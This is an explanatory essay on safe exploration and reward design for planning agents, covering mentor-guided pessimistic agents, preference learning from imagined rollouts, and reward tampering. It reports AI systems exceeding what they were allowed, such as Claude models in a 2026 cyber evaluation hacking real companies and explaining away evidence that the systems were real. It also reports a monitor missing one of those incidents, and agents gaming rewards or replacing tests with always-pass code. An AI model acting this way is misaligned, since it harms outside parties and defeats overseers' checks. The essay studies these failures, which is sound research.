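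*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible policy in any environment that a program can simulate. It proves that, given an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

A simplified example, not the original proof, shows where the problem comes from. An agent has a switch it has never pressed. In some possible worlds the switch starts giving reward on an unknown day, so an agent that must succeed in all of them can never stop trying it. In the real world the switch destroys the agent. Suppose the agent presses it with a chance of 1/2 on the first day, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. Its chance of surviving T days is 1/(T + 1), which is one in a thousand after 999 days and keeps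 falling towards zero. If the chances shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has an even chance of never pressing the switch. But it eventually stops experimenting for good, so it would never find out if the switch started giving reward after that.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the ergodicity assumption may have led researchers "entirely astray" in designing exploration for dangerous environments. Their theorem shows that an agent cannot both learn to do its best everywhere and be safe everywhere. It doesn't predict that a particular robot will destroy itself, because it concerns the very long run and a very demanding guarantee.

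### Counting failures

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, a million actions will cause about 100 failures. DayDreamer's walking robot took about 72,000 actions in its hour of practice, so it would have failed about seven times at that rate. That is acceptable when a failure means a fall onto a mat, but not when it means a burst pressure vessel.

Low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate by testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. So after 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does.

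Robot experiments are rarely large enough to rule out infrequent accidents. LeWAM had 90 trials on physical robots, and even if none had ended in an accident, the true accident rate could still be one in 30. Simulated tests are often too small as well. In Zhaohui Wang's navigation task, the planner that kept its distance from obstacles collided in two of 200 episodes, but its true collision rate could still be about 3 per cent.

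These calculations also assume that the agent and its surroundings stay the same. An agent that is still learning changes its policy between trials, so a record without failures is evidence about its earlier policies and may not apply to the current one. When there is only one plant and a failure would be irreversible, nobody can run the experiment to its end.

### What a world model can foresee

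A world model helps most by reducing the number of real trials, because the agent can make many of its mistakes in simulation instead. If each real action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, a model-free agent that needs a million real actions to learn a task can be expected to cause 100 failures, while a model-based agent that needs 72,000 can be expected to cause about seven.

The model can also predict some accidents in time to avoid them. If the workshop's records contain several cases in which a tool vibrated heavily and then broke, a rollout may predict a break, and the planner can select sharpening instead. People can also judge imagined behaviour before the agent tries it.

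None of this works for dangers that are absent from the data. An accident with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per action will probably not appear in a log of 5,000 actions, and the log of a machine that is still running cannot contain an accident that destroyed it. A model trained on that log has to extrapolate from the nearest familiar cases, all of which ended well. Wang and colleagues list incomplete data among the ordinary causes of unsafe decisions, alongside model bias and unsuitable objectives, because a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look acceptable.

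On a road or in a chemical plant, the model would learn the most about a danger from the events that people are trying to prevent.

### Curiosity

Many agents get an extra reward for exploring, often called a curiosity bonus. A common form is

adjusted reward = r + ηu

Here u is the model's uncertainty and η sets the strength of the bonus, which is the MOPO penalty with the sign reversed. The ensemble of five workshop models described earlier predicted about 10 parts for a familiar action, with a variance of 0.025, and an average of 9.6 parts for an unfamiliar one, with a variance of 18.3. With η = 0.1, the familiar action scores about 10.0 and the unfamiliar one 11.4, so the agent tries the unfamiliar one. It would do the same for any η above roughly 0.02. One of the five models predicted only 4 parts for the unfamiliar action. If that is because the action breaks the tool, the bonus has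 rewarded the agent for breaking it.

A world model makes curiosity more effective, which can be both useful and harmful. A model-free agent discovers that a situation is new only when it gets there, but a planner can search its rollouts for situations where its models disagree and seek them out.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) takes this idea to its theoretical limit with an agent called Inq. The more Inq expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to do so, even if it gets less reward. At the time, no other reinforcement learning agent had as strong a guarantee of becoming optimal, and experiments showed that the strategy also worked in practice for agents that consider a manageable number of models. But according to the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, this sort of guarantee leads to the agent's destruction or incapacity.

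A curiosity bonus does not account for harm, so its safety depends on the worst thing that can happen where the agent explores. It does not specifically steer the agent toward danger. In Zhaohui Wang's task, uncertainty was almost unrelated to closeness to an obstacle. Liu and colleagues gave such a bonus to a driving agent in a simulator. WAKER, a method in the survey by Wang and colleagues, also collects more data in the simulated environments where it estimates the world model's errors to be largest. Used this way, curiosity exposes the gaps in a model before the agent meets them on a real machine.

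### Records, demonstrations and recovery

The least risky way for an agent to gain experience is to learn from recordings of other operators before controlling anything, as Dreamer 4 did in Minecraft. This phase causes no new failures. However, a log contains little about actions the operators avoided, and it may be misleading about the actions they took, as with the relief valve. The agent's first use on the real system is therefore still an experiment. Once its policy differs from the operators', it starts to reach situations the log doesn't cover.

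Google's data-centre agent collected new data by making random changes to the settings, and it avoided large risks by keeping those changes within limits taken from past records. The limits were easy to set because the server floor warms slowly and the settings are simple numbers. Nobody can set comparable limits for everything a household robot might do.

Demonstrations provide a starting point in such tasks, and an agent such as MoDem-V2 can gradually move away from them. A stricter rule would allow only actions that a person has already taken in the same situation. Cohen and Hutter explain that this is too weak for complicated environments because the exact same situation rarely recurs, and if the environment changes, an action that was once safe may no longer be. Demonstrations also show safe behavior rather than where danger begins, so an agent that drifts away from that behavior has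 no example of how to recover.

Recovery policies are meant to fill that gap. In Recovery RL, introduced in 2020, one policy pursues the task and a second policy only tries to get the agent back to safety. A separate value function, trained in advance on recorded failures, estimates how likely the proposed action is to lead to a failure later on. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy takes over. Because the task policy never has to trade reward against safety, it can explore more freely in the region where the estimate is low. (This is related to the cost limits and shields that engineers add to finished agents.)

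The estimate has to cover enough time for the recovery policy to act. A vehicle that travels at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. If the warning comes when the obstacle is 30 metres away, no recovery policy can stop the vehicle in time. At 20 actions a second, four seconds is 80 steps, but DayDreamer's rollouts covered only 16. The value function would have to account for the other 64, which it can do only if it has learned from similar failures. Someone therefore still has to collect those failures, in a simulator or at low speed. The method also assumes that the system can reach a safe state, which a robot arm can do by stopping and holding still but an aircraft in flight can't.

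### An agent that expects the worst and asks for help

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent for dangers that nobody has listed. It keeps a large set of possible world models and weights each one by its probability given everything observed so far. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their weights add up to more than β. For each policy, it calculates the expected return in each of these models and keeps the lowest. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected return is highest.

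Suppose the workshop agent has three models and can cut at normal speed or try a faster one. Values run from 0 to 1.

| World model | Weight | Value of normal cutting | Value of fast cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cutting works well | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Fast cutting causes some wear | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fast cutting wrecks the machine | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the first two models are enough, because their weights add up to 0.97. The worst case for fast cutting is 0.7, so the agent tries it. With β = 0.98, the agent must also include the third model, which lowers the worst case to 0, so the agent stays with normal cutting. An agent that maximised the average value would choose fast cutting in both cases, because the average for fast cutting is about 0.77.

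On its own, the more pessimistic agent would never learn whether fast cutting is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps a set of weighted guesses about how the mentor acts. At each step it draws one world model and one guess at random, according to their weights, and calculates the return the mentor would get. It hands control to the mentor if this return exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, for example a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the agent draws the first model and a guess that the mentor would cut fast, the difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so it hands over with a probability of 15 per cent. It also hands over whenever its own pessimistic value is zero. If the mentor cuts fast and nothing breaks, the third model loses weight, and the agent may later cut fast without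 the mentor.

The main guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as an explosion. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The proof relies on a second model, identical to the true one except that all rewards are zero forever once E has happened, and c compares w with the weight of this second model. Until E happens, the two models predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set the agent consults. In that model any plan that causes E is worth nothing, so the agent picks a different plan or asks the mentor, even if nobody has defined E or thought of it.

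The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting a mentor choose the actions for a period beforehand can help, because it raises w, the weight of the true model. If w rises to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

They also prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two harmless actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one.

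The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The true environment must be one of the agent's models, and the mentor's true policy must be one of its guesses.
- A program must be able to detect E within the computing limits that define the agent's set of models.
- The rewards the agent really receives must always be above some minimum greater than zero.
- The mentor must be trustworthy, because the guarantee does not cover what the mentor does while in control.

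The learned world models that robots use are always approximations, so they fail the first condition almost by definition. The full agent also needs far more computing power than anyone has, and Cohen and Hutter do not offer a practical algorithm for a powerful version. It is unclear from their long-run results how long the mentor has to stay available. The agent also treats all new events alike, so raising β makes it avoid more harmless novelties and useful discoveries as well as more disasters. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism, planning for the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

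There is little practical evidence for mentor-guided exploration. Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, whose probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. In a simple environment with irreversible outcomes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing agents with guarantees of optimality. The result is encouraging for the principle, but a factory is far more complex. Designers can still borrow the two main ideas, which are to plan with the worst of several plausible models and to call a person when that model predicts disaster. An ensemble of five networks can serve as the set of models, but the guarantee no longer holds, because all five may fail to predict the same danger.

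### Where the training environment ends

Developers often let an agent explore freely in a simulator or a test network because nothing inside it is real. This is safe only if the environment is as isolated as they think. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a case in which it was not. The agents were language models without a separate world model, and they were being evaluated, not trained, so the case is evidence about the boundaries of test environments but provides little evidence about planning with learned models.

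According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models were supposed to search for a hidden piece of information in a fictional computer network. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the public internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, and neither company noticed.

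Models then broke into the systems of three real organisations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which gave it access to a security company. An internal research model entered a third organisation's systems and stopped after concluding that they were real.

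The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. It suspended its cyber evaluations on the day the review began. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Almost all public details come from Anthropic, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) also relies on its account.

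The 141,006 runs include every run in which a model might have obtained internet access, so the rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, does not measure how often models caused harm when the connection was open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

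In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, since the models had been told that everything was simulated. Its September assessment is harsher on the models, attributing the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

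In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

If a model-based agent has practised only in an environment that resets after every episode, its world model has been trained on no examples of lasting damage, and the agent will plan as though nothing it does is permanent. An open connection, a live valve or a real customer account in the test environment would then expose people to an agent trained to experiment freely.

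Anthropic lists checks that could have caught the fault, such as testing every route to the internet before an evaluation and monitoring the runs as they happen. Its instructions could also have specified which systems were off limits. However, even an isolated environment can fail, as in the OpenAI case, where the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Monitors can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, those that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but one type that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

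## Choosing a reward where there is no score

An agent can explore safely and predict accurately but still do the wrong thing, because its reward determines which of the predicted results it prefers. Go avoids this problem because the players want to win and the reward is +1 for winning. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AlphaZero that gets −1 for a win and +1 for a loss, which the same training would make superhuman at losing.

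The workshop machine is different because its reward is only a count of parts, while its owner wants parts that customers can use, made without injuring anyone or ruining the machine. Leike, Krueger and colleagues wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that the objective of a real task is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. Any reward the designer writes down is therefore a stand-in for the real goal.

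Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines it as exploiting a loophole in a proxy reward, which the agent maximises, while doing badly on the true reward, which is often unavailable. The loophole can be in the task, such as an answer key left where the agent can find it, or in a learned model that scores the agent's work.

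### How better planning makes it worse

Suppose the workshop's counter registers every piece of metal that drops down a chute. The agent could spend three minutes changing the feed so that the machine cuts the metal into useless slivers, which would then drop down the chute at 30 per minute. The tool is worn at the start, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Planning horizon | Best plan that makes real parts | Plan that makes slivers |
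|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 12.2 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 16.3 | 21.9 |
| 6 minutes | 22.2 | 59.3 |

A planner that makes parts when it looks three minutes ahead makes slivers when it looks four minutes ahead. The world model correctly predicts that the slivers will drop and that the counter will count them, so this is specification gaming. In model exploitation, by contrast, the predicted reward never arrives. A more accurate world model therefore protects against model exploitation but can make specification gaming easier, since a cruder model might not have predicted the slivers. Replanning does not prevent specification gaming either, because every new observation matches the model's predictions.

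*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers reward hacking and model exploitation in one theory and finds that both are essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. When the set is finite, some conditions guarantee that a reward cannot be hacked, but the paper finds no matching conditions that rule out model exploitation.

Leike and colleagues list the planning horizon and the number of search simulations among the settings that improve an agent's performance. They expect better agents to behave in more surprising and unintended ways, but also to be more competent at avoiding unsafe states. In the workshop, a longer horizon would also help the agent foresee that a tool will break. The agent would avoid breaking the tool because a broken tool makes no parts, but it would have no such reason to avoid injuring someone if the injury did not reduce the number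 of parts made.

### Measured cases

The best-known historical case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, which OpenAI described in 2016. The agent, which had no world model, collected points by going round in circles while its boat was on fire, instead of following the course. The game's score was exact, but it rewarded something other than the racing the designers wanted. Byrnes uses the example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

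*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, to judge whether a simulated robot arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. Over five training runs, the reward from the vision-language model rose while true success stayed at zero. The model often classified the task as complete as soon as the arm picked up the nut. Neither of the two learning methods in the study uses a world model, so the agents had to come across these errors by trial and error, whereas a planner with a world model could search its rollouts for them.

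The remedy was to improve the instruction given to the vision-language model, using three to ten demonstrations on which a person had marked the moment of success. A second model proposes new wordings, and the program keeps a wording if it improves this score:

share of failures correctly rejected + 0.01 × share of successes correctly accepted

The weight is small because false successes do much more harm than missed ones. But this means a wording that rejects everything scores 1.00, higher than the 0.989 for one that rejects 98 per cent of failures and accepts 90 per cent of successes. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. The improved instructions led to better policies across the simulated tasks and also worked on a physical arm that learned to put a lid on a pot.

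*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a vision-language model that answered questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Rewards that also depended on the answer being correct produced over four times as much accuracy per unit of reward gained. The model had no separate world model and did not act in a physical environment, so the result is more relevant to choosing a reward than to planning.

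*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) trained the world model itself, which generates videos of robot tasks. When two general-purpose measures of video quality served as the reward, some videos scored highly even though the robot had not completed its task. An agent later trained inside such a model could learn to treat unfinished tasks as successes.

The best evidence of specification gaming by an agent that planned with a world model during training comes from MuZero's video compression. Much of the bitrate saving was specific to the quality measure used in the reward, though this is a mild case because viewers still benefited. The claim that planning with a learned model makes specification gaming worse rests more on theory than on experiments.

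### Three sources of reward

Designers can base the reward on a measured quantity, such as speed, temperature or energy use. Such quantities are easy to measure frequently, but the reward leaves out anything that isn't measured. Even a simple physical goal can be awkward to measure. MoDem-V2 detected success in its table task by tracking coloured pixels, a method Gumbsch and colleagues call fragile.

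Automatic tests are a natural source of reward for software agents because a program either passes them or fails. However, the agent only needs to pass the tests. Byrnes cites a case from DeepMind's research in which an agent could score highly by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. He also compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. Only the penalty for lying sounds sensible, but the two are the same because the reward function can respond only to lies it detects.

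The third source is a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how a person would score the agent's behaviour. Leike and colleagues base this approach on the assumptions that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, someone who cannot drive a racing car can still see that it has left the road. The agent can then learn to do things that its teacher cannot, but it may also find behaviour that the reward model would score highly and a person would not.

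### Learning from imagined behaviour

A person can correct such errors only after seeing the behaviour, which is dangerous if the agent has to perform it first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had the agent imagine it instead. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. A world model learns from recordings, without any rewards.
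2. A program uses the world model to construct imagined sequences of behaviour.
3. A person labels each step in them as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several reward networks learn from the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied.
5. The agent plans with the world model and the learned reward, using model-predictive control.

In step 2, the program looks for four kinds of sequence. The first kind makes the reward networks disagree, and a label resolves the disagreement. The second has the highest predicted reward, which exposes specification gaming before the agent acts on it. The third has the lowest predicted reward and provides examples of danger. The fourth is unlike any earlier sequence and adds variety.

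The search maximises

usefulness of the sequence + λ × log(probability of the sequence)

where the world model supplies the probability. With a high λ the sequences are realistic but may not be informative. With λ at zero they can be physically impossible, and a person may not understand them.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that always gave the correct label. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only for behaviour from the training environment recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

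The researchers had designed this task so that unrealistic queries would work best. With λ at zero, the program could ask about any position in the square, whether or not the agent could get there. The result therefore shows the value of asking about unfamiliar situations, but it is weak evidence about how accurate the world model has to be. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when its sequences had to follow the world model exactly.

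In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with human contractors. The agent saw a simulated 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. One contractor then spent ten hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each, rating how good each moment was.

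The agent ate two of the three apples on average. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a model-free agent, and most of those falls were the contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed all recordings of falls and retrained everything, the finished agent was not significantly less safe. The contractors marked the area near the edge as bad, which made up for the missing recordings. This works only for dangers that a person can recognise in the picture.

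The contractors drew higher curves as the agent got closer to an apple, so the best policy was to walk up to an apple and stay there. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which normally means that the agent has eaten the apple. In principle, an agent might also earn the bonus by approaching an apple and quickly turning away, since the curves counted only visible apples. The agent did eat apples, so this was evidently not a serious problem with a planner that compared just 128 random sequences at a time, but a stronger planner might exploit it.

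### Adding safety reasons

ReQueST's labels do not prioritize safety. In a later version for the car-racing game, a good step was worth 10 points, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −1. A step equally likely to be good or unsafe has an expected score of 4.5, so the agent prefers it to a step that is certain to be neutral.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method that asks people for reasons as well as preferences. Like ReQueST, it starts with a world model trained on recordings. A person then drives inside the world model for about five minutes in total and deliberately makes mistakes. This replaces ReQueST's search, which took over three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip.

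Next, the person watches pairs of short clips from these imagined drives and says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, the program records a full preference for it, with a label of 1. If both are safe, the person picks the better one, which gets a label of 0.75. If both are unsafe, or equally good, the label is 0.5. The reward model learns to match these labels with the formula

probability of preferring clip A = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

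where A and B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. A label of 0.75 is matched exactly when A is 1.1 points above B. No finite gap matches a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. The agent then plans with the learned reward, as in ReQueST. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that this gives safety priority, but the proof concerns the pressure on the reward model during training and does not guarantee that the agent will avoid unsafe states.

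In the racing game, a person took about 66 minutes to make 500 comparisons. The trained car slowed down for bends and almost never touched the grass, which counted as unsafe. It drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on preferences without reasons, but it also covered less of the track. When a second person provided the answers, the car scored 2,086 on average and stayed off the grass in all ten trials. A model-free agent with access to the true reward scored about 2,800, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. DROPJ's agent made no such errors in training because it trained only in imagination, although the people who recorded the original drives sometimes left the road on purpose.

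With more than one hazard, designers can also get the weights wrong, since these are another stand-in for what they want. When the researchers gave avoiding grass slightly less weight than avoiding potholes, the car hit very few potholes but drove on the grass more, sometimes just to keep its distance from potholes. In a version with other cars, a lower weight for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

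The method depends on the world model in several ways:

- With 25 recorded drives instead of 600, the car did only slightly worse. With 10, it could barely drive.
- Both labellers skipped 172 of 600 comparisons, partly because the world model had produced impossible images.
- A change in the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but performance dropped sharply when both changed.

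The answers must also be accurate, especially when a clip is unsafe. The car's behaviour held up when 60 per cent of the answers comparing two safe clips were wrong, but it collapsed when more than about 15 per cent of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. Even a careful labeller could make such errors if the world model is unfaithful. If the model leaves the worker's hand out of the clip, a person watching will call it safe. Nobody has yet tested DROPJ on a physical machine.

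### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Asking people to judge behaviour also limits what an agent can learn. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that an agent rewarded for what an expert approves in advance cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A reward for a cake recipe would be grounded if it came from diners reporting that the cake tasted good, rather than from a cook's opinion of the recipe. Their examples of grounded signals include exam results, profit, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

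An agent trained on a single signal would make a poor general assistant, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes a neural network that combines many signals. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and returns one number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be the result of a Spanish exam.

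The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the network changes its combination of signals to raise that satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, in which the agent maximises the current combination while the network adjusts it more slowly. A few reports could then guide a lot of learning from measurements. Their agent would also have a world model, which might predict how a recommendation will affect the user's heart rate or sleep.

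### Testing the fitness reward

Silver and Sutton do not give a formula for the fitness reward, so suppose the daily reward is steps in thousands, plus hours of sleep, minus a tenth of the resting heart rate. Heart rate is subtracted because a lower resting rate usually indicates better fitness. If a user takes 8,000 steps, sleeps seven hours and has a resting heart rate of 70, the agent earns 8 + 7 − 7 = 8 points.

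| Change | Extra reward | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| A walk of 3,000 steps | 3 | Some exercise |
| An hour with the step tracker on a shaking machine, at 120 counts a minute | 7.2 | Nothing |
| A sedative that adds three hours of sleep | 3 | Drowsiness and possible harm |
| A drug that lowers resting heart rate by 10 beats | 1 | No extra fitness |

The machine earns more reward than the walk, and the sedative earns the same amount. Byrnes's own examples include a tracker attached to a paint shaker, a user drugged to sleep, and a user forced to exercise endlessly under threat of death. For the Spanish goal, he suggests that an agent could bribe the examiner, or acquire money around the world in case it helps with the exam.

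How far an agent could go to increase its reward depends on the actions available to it. An app that only sends messages cannot force anyone to exercise, but it could recommend sleeping pills or nag a user with an injured knee to keep walking. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents that are much better at planning in the real world. His extreme examples show what the reward would favour if such an agent had the means, not what a fitness app is likely to do now.

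Silver and Sutton answer that the user would complain and the network would change the combination. Byrnes thinks this fails because all the available combinations have the same weakness. If the network stops counting sleep, the agent has no reason to sedate the user, but it can still shake the tracker. If the network stops counting steps as well, the agent can still use the heart drug. Byrnes imagines a network that sets weights on 100 such measurements and calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit".

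Byrnes admits that he may have misread the proposal. Silver and Sutton give little detail and have not described a reward network that would work. A network that also takes in conversations with the user could learn to penalise sedation in general, making it more flexible than a set of fixed weights. But it would then depend on the user's reactions, which an agent could also influence, for example by deceiving the user. Byrnes's objection is strongest against rewards made only of physical measurements, and he has not shown that every possible reward network would fail.

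### The case for gradual correction

Silver and Sutton do not expect to get the reward right at the first attempt. They compare correcting it to the way people change the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming them. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened, but they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

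Engineers already work this way. If an agent behaves badly, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes agrees that the approach works well today and expects it to keep working for some time, but he thinks it will eventually fail with agents capable enough to plan around the corrections.

Even without such agents, users can correct a problem only if they notice it before it does serious harm. A tracker on a shaking machine is easy to spot and does little harm, but a dangerous drug may do lasting damage before anyone complains. Silver and Sutton note that physical experience takes time, which may slow AI progress. A world model weakens this limit, because an agent can simulate thousands of weeks and find a loophole before the user has lived through one.

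Designers can also delay the reward. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes suggests that people could hold a reward button and press it only when they are sure they will not regret it, such as when the money an agent claims to have earned is in the bank. The agent would get fewer rewards to learn from, but it would no longer be rewarded for work that only looked good at first. A commenter objected that waiting for human approval would remove much of the value of automation, and that companies would have to solve specification gaming anyway to build highly capable agents. Byrnes thinks they could make profitable agents without solving it, as long as customers can eventually tell whether the work succeeded. If he is right, commercial pressure will lead companies to fix only the failures that customers notice.

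### Research on reward functions

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and that the rest covers how to maximise it. He wants researchers to study the reward function as a subject in its own right. He suggests, among other things, finding out how the human brain's innate rewards lead people, at least sometimes, to be compassionate and follow social norms. He has only tentative hypotheses about this, and he accepts that a suitable reward function for a very capable agent may not exist.

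ReQueST, DROPJ and the work on vision-language models are all attempts to design better rewards, so reward design is less neglected than the textbook comparison suggests. However, they mostly teach an agent one task that a person can judge from a short clip. The effects of a fitness plan take months to appear, so a person can't judge them from 20 frames of video.

ReQueST's search for sequences with the highest predicted reward could still help with such goals. Before giving an agent the fitness reward, the designers could use a strong planner to find the highest-scoring weeks and show them to the user. If the top week included a machine that shakes the tracker, the designers would know that the reward needed fixing. The search would find only loopholes that the world model can represent, so if the model had learned only from people wearing their trackers, the search might never find a week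 in which the user takes the tracker off.

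## Agents that can alter their reward or influence the people who give it

Even a well-chosen reward for a user's fitness reaches the agent through a tracker, a program and the user's own reports. Unlike a chess program, an agent that acts in the world may be able to affect all three. A good world model can predict how interfering with them would change the reward, just as it can predict how cutting affects a tool.

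Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this chain the reward process. It usually consists of a program that computes the reward, the data that the program receives, and some way for a user to correct the program. Reward tampering means raising the reward by changing this process. The agent that runs the workshop machine could do so in three ways:

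- It could rewrite the counter's program to report 100 parts a minute.
- It could trick the engineer who maintains the program into making that change.
- It could shine a flashing lamp into the counter's sensor, so that the unchanged program counts flashes as parts.

Everitt and colleagues classify the first two as tampering with the reward function and the third as tampering with its input. Cutting metal into slivers, by contrast, was specification gaming, because the pieces were real, the sensor worked and the counting program was unaltered. The categories overlap somewhat, since Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming. The two problems need different remedies. A counter that also weighed each part would stop the agent from gaining reward by cutting slivers, but it would not help if the agent could rewrite the counter.

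### Scoring plans with today's reward function

An agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward process if it can change the process and would get more reward by doing so. Everitt and colleagues look for such incentives by drawing causal diagrams, with arrows that lead from the agent's actions to its rewards. If no path from an action to a reward runs through the reward function, the agent gains nothing by altering that function. If there is such a path, an incentive is possible but not certain.

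Three possible plans for the workshop machine each last three minutes and start with a worn tool, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the first plan, the agent sharpens the tool and cuts twice. In the second, it spends a minute rewriting the counter's program and then does nothing while the program reports 100 parts a minute. In the third, it spends the first minute setting up the lamp.

| Plan | Scored by the program running at the time | Scored by the program running now |
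|---|---|---|
| Sharpen, cut, cut | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Rewrite the program, then idle | 171 | 0 |
| Set up the lamp, then idle | 171 | 171 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses the first column. It predicts the rewards it will receive, whichever program produces them, so it prefers tampering to work. The second column shows current-reward-function optimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent predicts what will happen and scores it with its current reward function. The current program would count no parts after the rewrite, so rewriting it is worth nothing. The lamp is still worth 171, because the current program would receive false readings and count them as usual.

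MuZero and Dreamer learn to predict the reward they receive, so they belong in the first column. ReQueST scores imagined states with a separate reward network, so it is closer to the second. None of them would predict 171 for a plan unless it had learned in training how a rewritten program or a lamp affects the count. Tampering, like specification gaming, therefore becomes more likely as the world model improves.

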